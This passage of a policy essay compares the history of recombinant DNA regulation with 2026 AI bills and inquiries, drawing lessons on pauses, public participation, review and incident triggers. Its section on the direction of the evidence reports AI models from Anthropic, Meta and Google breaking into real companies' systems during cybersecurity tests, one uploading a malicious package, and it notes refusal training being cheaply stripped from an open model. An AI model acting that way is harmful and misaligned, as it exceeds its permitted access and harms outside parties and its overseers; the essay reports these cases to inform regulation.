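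Senate negotiators were working on a stricter text in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care. It would also override state laws, the issue that helped stop the recombinant DNA bills in 1978.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban developing or deploying such systems, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for offenders.

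The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would halt work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. No parliamentary inquiry had recommended any of this. The sponsors cited industry leaders' warnings about losing control, and some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

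| Bill or draft | Main contents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act | Voluntary standards, research, training, penalties for fraud | In House committees since April |
| CREATE AI Act | Shared computing power and data for researchers | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Rules for advanced models, three-year override of some state laws | Discussion draft of June |
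| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports, national standards in place of state rules | In House committees since July |
| Senate negotiators' text | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | Draft of September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban, temporary pause, new federal department | Unveiled in September, not passed |

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the ban little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for some AI legislation, though not necessarily for a ban. President Trump can still veto a bill, and his administration prefers agreements with AI companies to regulation. In September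 it announced an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Leading Democrats now want more inquiries as well as laws. In a letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and suggested a select committee with its own powers and resources (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His plan would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate without waiting for the joint committee's findings, including legislation to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Meanwhile, the new committee and the existing ones would oversee the industry.

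## What the genetic engineering record suggests for AI

If Congress opens the new AI inquiries that leading Democrats have proposed, its members will probably hear a lot about genetic engineering. Scientists and others discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference (Science History Institute, *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*). Michigan Public (2025) quoted a description of the 1975 meeting as a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. The published lessons for AI conflict, and each fits only part of what happened.

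### Whether restraint bought time

The most hopeful lesson is that scientists can pause dangerous work, agree on precautions and then carry on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses Asilomar to counter the claim that safety rules would make a country lose the AI race. In its account, biologists paused their work, assessed the risks and set graded levels of containment, and decades of productive research followed. This account is mostly accurate. Even biologists who disagreed with the 1974 moratorium observed it, it lasted about seven months, and the NIH relaxed its rules once the evidence supported doing so.

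Nobody can show that the Asilomar precautions prevented a disaster, because the organisms turned out to be nearly harmless. Grace asks what would have happened if they had been dangerous. In one example, organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. If an escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. Grace also notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can organise restraint, but not that their restraint would be enough against a severe danger.

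The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a similar pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that the field, including many signatories, promptly ignored the letter.

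Vermeer's explanation is that biologists in the 1970s agreed about the risks and AI researchers did not. That can only be part of it, since the biologists also disagreed among themselves. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar, and so did Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene cloning. How much work each pause would stop probably mattered more. The 1974 letter asked biologists to defer two kinds of experiment and left them free to continue their other work, while the 2023 letter asked companies to stop improving their main product.

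Grace found another weakness in self-restraint. Biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Robert Pollack, whose objection made Berg drop part of his SV40 experiment, said he would probably have explained away the same worry about his own work. AI developers probably share this bias, even if they are sincere about safety.

### Who gets to ask the questions

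In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that Asilomar's main success was keeping experts in control. The organisers confined the discussion to hazards that biologists knew how to reduce, and the public could learn the conclusions but had no say in which questions were discussed. In their view, the Future of Life Institute did the same in January 2017, when it invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar and published 23 principles for AI. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, argues that this kind of self-government protects scientists' freedom for a while but eventually produces "reactive distrust".

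In June 1976, on the evening the NIH announced its Guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" The historian Luis Campos returns to this hearing in a recent essay because the question of who has a say is coming up again with AI. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* summarises the essay.

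A citizen-led board met in public twice a week that autumn and listened to scientists defend competing safety proposals. It accepted the research, but Cambridge added a biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits the process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The industry might well have come anyway, since the city has two leading universities. But the board clearly did not drive it away, contrary to what opponents of public involvement tend to predict.

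Critics of expert control have better evidence from Europe. The German Enquete commission met in private, turned away witnesses from the alternative movement, and wrote little about biological weapons or the ownership of seeds, both of which later mattered a great deal. Danish politicians made the best forecast of the period in an open debate, when they predicted that weedkiller-tolerant crops would keep farmers dependent on spraying. Self-regulation is harder to blame for public distrust. The United States relied on it more than Europe did, yet engineered crops met far more resistance in Europe, which had statutes and public hearings.

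Blue and Hogan criticized the 2017 principles for dwelling on speculative dangers while neglecting known harms such as surveillance and biased software. This part of their argument has become weaker, because AI models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests, so loss of control is no longer just speculation. This does not weaken their complaint about who was invited.

### Which kinds of AI the precedent fits

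Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and thinks each precedent fits different circumstances. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. If AI poses little risk, governments could mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. He recommends the genetic engineering model for AI that could do great harm but that many people can build. Inspecting a few large sites would not be enough in that case, so trusted institutions would have to turn researchers' shared norms into rules.

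This is more careful than treating AI as one thing, but a system can move from one category to another. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example from California, where the governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. One projection showed the cost of that much computing falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. By early 2025, Anthropic had reportedly trained a model with almost as many operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

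An AI model that only a handful of companies can afford today may be within reach of many others in a few years. Gene splicing spread similarly, from two Californian laboratories in 1973 to student courses. Regulators who choose a system for governing AI therefore also need to plan for the system that will replace it.

Vermeer also lists recombinant DNA as a technology without military uses, because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. But the Soviet biological weapons programme used the same techniques as civilian laboratories, so genetic engineering is more like AI in this respect than he allows.

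### Expertise and revision

Lindsey draws his lessons from steamboats, food law and early motor vehicles. In 1838 the US Congress required inspectors to check that steamboats were safe, but it did not define "safe" and left local judges to choose the inspectors. In 1852 at least 70 people died in a disaster on the *Henry Clay*, which was racing another boat on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress tightened the rules that year but did not create a central inspection service until 1871.

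Britain made the opposite mistake. An 1865 law limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the law also applied to the light motor cars of the 1890s. Lindsey concludes that a law on new technology needs technical expertise, central oversight and regular revision.

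German experience supports Lindsey on expertise, since the states that enforced the Genetic Engineering Act had few specialists and relied on detailed rules instead. He is also right about revision. The NIH relaxed its Guidelines in less than three years, but the EU's new rules for gene-edited plants, which bypass a list of techniques from 1990, will not apply until 2028.

His argument for central oversight is weaker. Three American agencies have shared the regulation of biotechnology since 1986, with gaps and disputes but no known disaster. The steamboat law failed because it was too vague, and the red-flag law because it was too exact. A competent body with the power to change the details would have helped in both cases.

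### Organisms and software

Someone has to grow, store and handle an engineered bacterium, but an AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread through file-sharing networks soon after the company offered them to selected researchers.

Vermeer's history of encryption shows how hard it is to control software. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and the weaker versions that companies made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Training the biggest AI models, by contrast, takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But as training gets cheaper, fewer dangerous models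 will need a large data centre.

Engineered organisms are harder to control than AI models in one respect, since they multiply without anyone's help. Nobody could recall the engineered grass that escaped from test fields in Oregon, but nobody can recall a published AI model either.

Software also has no lasting equivalent of the weakened bacteria that the NIH required for riskier experiments. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Abiri cites researchers who cheaply removed this training from one of Meta's downloadable models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. If only the developers of the most advanced closed models have to take precautions, a few months later other people may have similar capabilities without the safeguards.

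### Funders and companies

The NIH paid for most of the American research on recombinant DNA, so it could make its Guidelines a condition of funding without waiting for Congress. No public funder has similar power over the companies that build the most capable AI. In a 2008 passage that Blue and Hogan quote, Berg wrote that publicly funded scientists should act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

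The early biotechnology companies behaved better than this warning suggests. Grace reports that they followed the Guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. But voluntary arrangements were vulnerable to competition even then, as the rivalry between Novo and Nordisk Gentofte in Denmark showed, and AI companies are competing for much larger markets.

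The small number of companies is also an advantage. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that biologists found it easier to agree in 1975 because their field was small, and that competition and commercial pressure would make agreement harder today. Officials should also find it easier to inspect a few large companies than hundreds of university laboratories, if a legislature gives them the power to do so.

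### The direction of the evidence

By 1977, several of the biologists who had warned about recombinant DNA were less worried, and each year without an accident made looser rules easier to defend. The evidence on AI in 2026 is less reassuring. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

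Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but it judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Other companies had similar trouble. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) reported a break-in by a Meta model, and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

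The NIH's two barriers were the laboratory and the weakened organism. In Anthropic's tests, the equivalents of both failed. The models had an open connection to the internet, and their training did not stop them from using it. These were tests of hacking ability, so they reveal little about the risks of ordinary use. But they make it unsafe to assume that AI rules can loosen over time just because the rules for gene splicing did.

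Biologists also had longer to study the same organism. They worked with K-12 for decades, so a 1970s study of its survival still applied to much of the laboratory work done in 1990. AI companies often replace their leading models within months, and good behaviour by one model is only weak evidence about the next. Regulators will therefore need to test new models even if the old ones passed.

### Six years and fourteen months

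In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. The best AI system scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the test in September 2026, about 14 months after the launch. Germany took 72 months, roughly five times as long, to go from creating its Enquete commission to having a Genetic Engineering Act in force. The table applies the German timetable to an imaginary AI inquiry created in the month that Tier 4 appeared.

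| Step in Germany | Months after the commission's creation | Same step for an AI inquiry created in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission presents its report, January 1987 | 31 | February 2028 |
| Bundestag adopts its resolution on the report, October 1989 | 64 | November 2030 |
| Bundestag passes the Act, March 1990 | 69 | April 2031 |
| Act takes effect, July 1990 | 72 | July 2031 |

The members of this inquiry would still have been hearing witnesses when GPT-6 Astra got its score, 17 months before their report.

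The comparison is rough. A mathematics score does not measure how dangerous an AI system is or how many people use it, and the two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI revised the test. Legislatures can also work faster than the Bundestag did. For example, the US House task force on AI reported within a year.

Still, the German parliament could take six years without its law becoming outdated because the Act of 1990 dealt with much the same technique that Cohen and Boyer had demonstrated in 1973. Members of an AI inquiry who base their advice on current systems can expect those systems to be out of date before legislators vote on a law. This has already happened to the German AI commission, which overlooked general-purpose models.

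The commission took 31 months to produce its report, and the Bundestag then took 33 months to respond, but it dealt with the bill itself in less than five months. A quicker response would have saved more time than shorter hearings. In 1986 the Danish parliament passed its Act four months after a motion demanding a law, largely because officials had already drafted one.

### Four choices for legislators

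A legislature that opens an AI inquiry has to decide how broad its mandate should be. The German mandate of 1984 focused on uses of genetic engineering that were already foreseeable, which helps explain what the commission missed. In *Lessons From 1955*, Frazier (2025) recommends a much broader approach, modelled on a congressional inquiry into automation. A subcommittee held nine days of hearings on economic growth, jobs, education, local communities and labour relations, and made 11 recommendations. Frazier thinks current AI policy is too narrow by comparison.

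The objection to a broad inquiry is that it can produce more advice than anyone will use. The German commission's 150 or more recommendations spent almost three years in 13 committees. The Warnock committee had a narrower subject, and its main proposals on embryos became law. Frazier's example does not resolve this objection, because he does not trace what Congress did with the 11 recommendations. A reasonable compromise would let members investigate widely but require them to choose a few urgent measures and publish draft legislation for those.

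Legislators could also require the government to reply by a fixed date. It would have to accept or reject each recommendation, give its reasons, and state what it had been planning before the inquiry reported. The last requirement would make it much easier to tell later whether the inquiry made a difference.

A duty to reply is probably the cheapest of the four measures, but a government can satisfy it by describing what it already does, as the German government often did in its answer of December 1990. British governments normally answer Commons select committees within about two months, but in 2023 the government left the science committee's proposed AI bill out of its programme. The duty should not force a government to agree, since elected ministers are entitled to refuse advice. It would at least put the refusal on record while the members of the inquiry can still challenge it.

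A third possibility is to decide in advance which events will trigger action. For example, a law could require a developer whose model enters outside systems during a test to stop similar tests, inform a regulator within days and wait for permission to resume. Legislators would then have less to improvise after an accident. Congress passed its second steamboat law only 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster, and left inspections to local officials, a weakness it did not fix for another 19 years.

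Legislators can list only the events they foresee, and none of the six parliamentary AI inquiries gave much attention to agents. Thresholds also go out of date. The Californian bill would have let an agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but not lower the $100 million training-cost threshold, so more models would have fallen outside the law as training became cheaper. Requiring developers to stop work after an incident also gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

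It would help to base triggers on what a system does rather than on its cost or the technique behind it. Under the NIH's technique-based rules, the ice-minus bacteria needed approval while similar bacteria that scientists understood less well did not. The law would also have to protect employees who report incidents and punish companies that hide them.

The last choice is when to review the law. Frazier suggests sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the legislature renews it. The American restriction on germline modification already works this way. A sunset clause prevents legislators from forgetting a rule, but it lets opponents end the rule by delaying a vote. It can also end a law just before it is needed, as would have happened with Zimmerman's two-year bill of 1978.

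Reviews without an expiry date also have problems. In 1992 the Bundestag chose a three-year interval, which was too short for its own committees but more than twice as long as AI took to master FrontierMath's hardest tier. Companies can also use a review to weaken rules that nobody has tried yet. The EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Splitting the review in two would meet most of these objections. A regulator could adjust thresholds and testing methods every few months, tightening or loosening them as the evidence required, and publish its reasons. Parliament could review the law every two or three years, with the existing rules staying in force until it changed them. The duty to review should be in the statute, as Austria's duty to report on genetic engineering is.

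A regulator could test each new AI model only if it had enough qualified staff. Germany's Federal Health Office had five regular posts for genetic engineering, and an office of that size could not test every model, whatever powers the law gave it.
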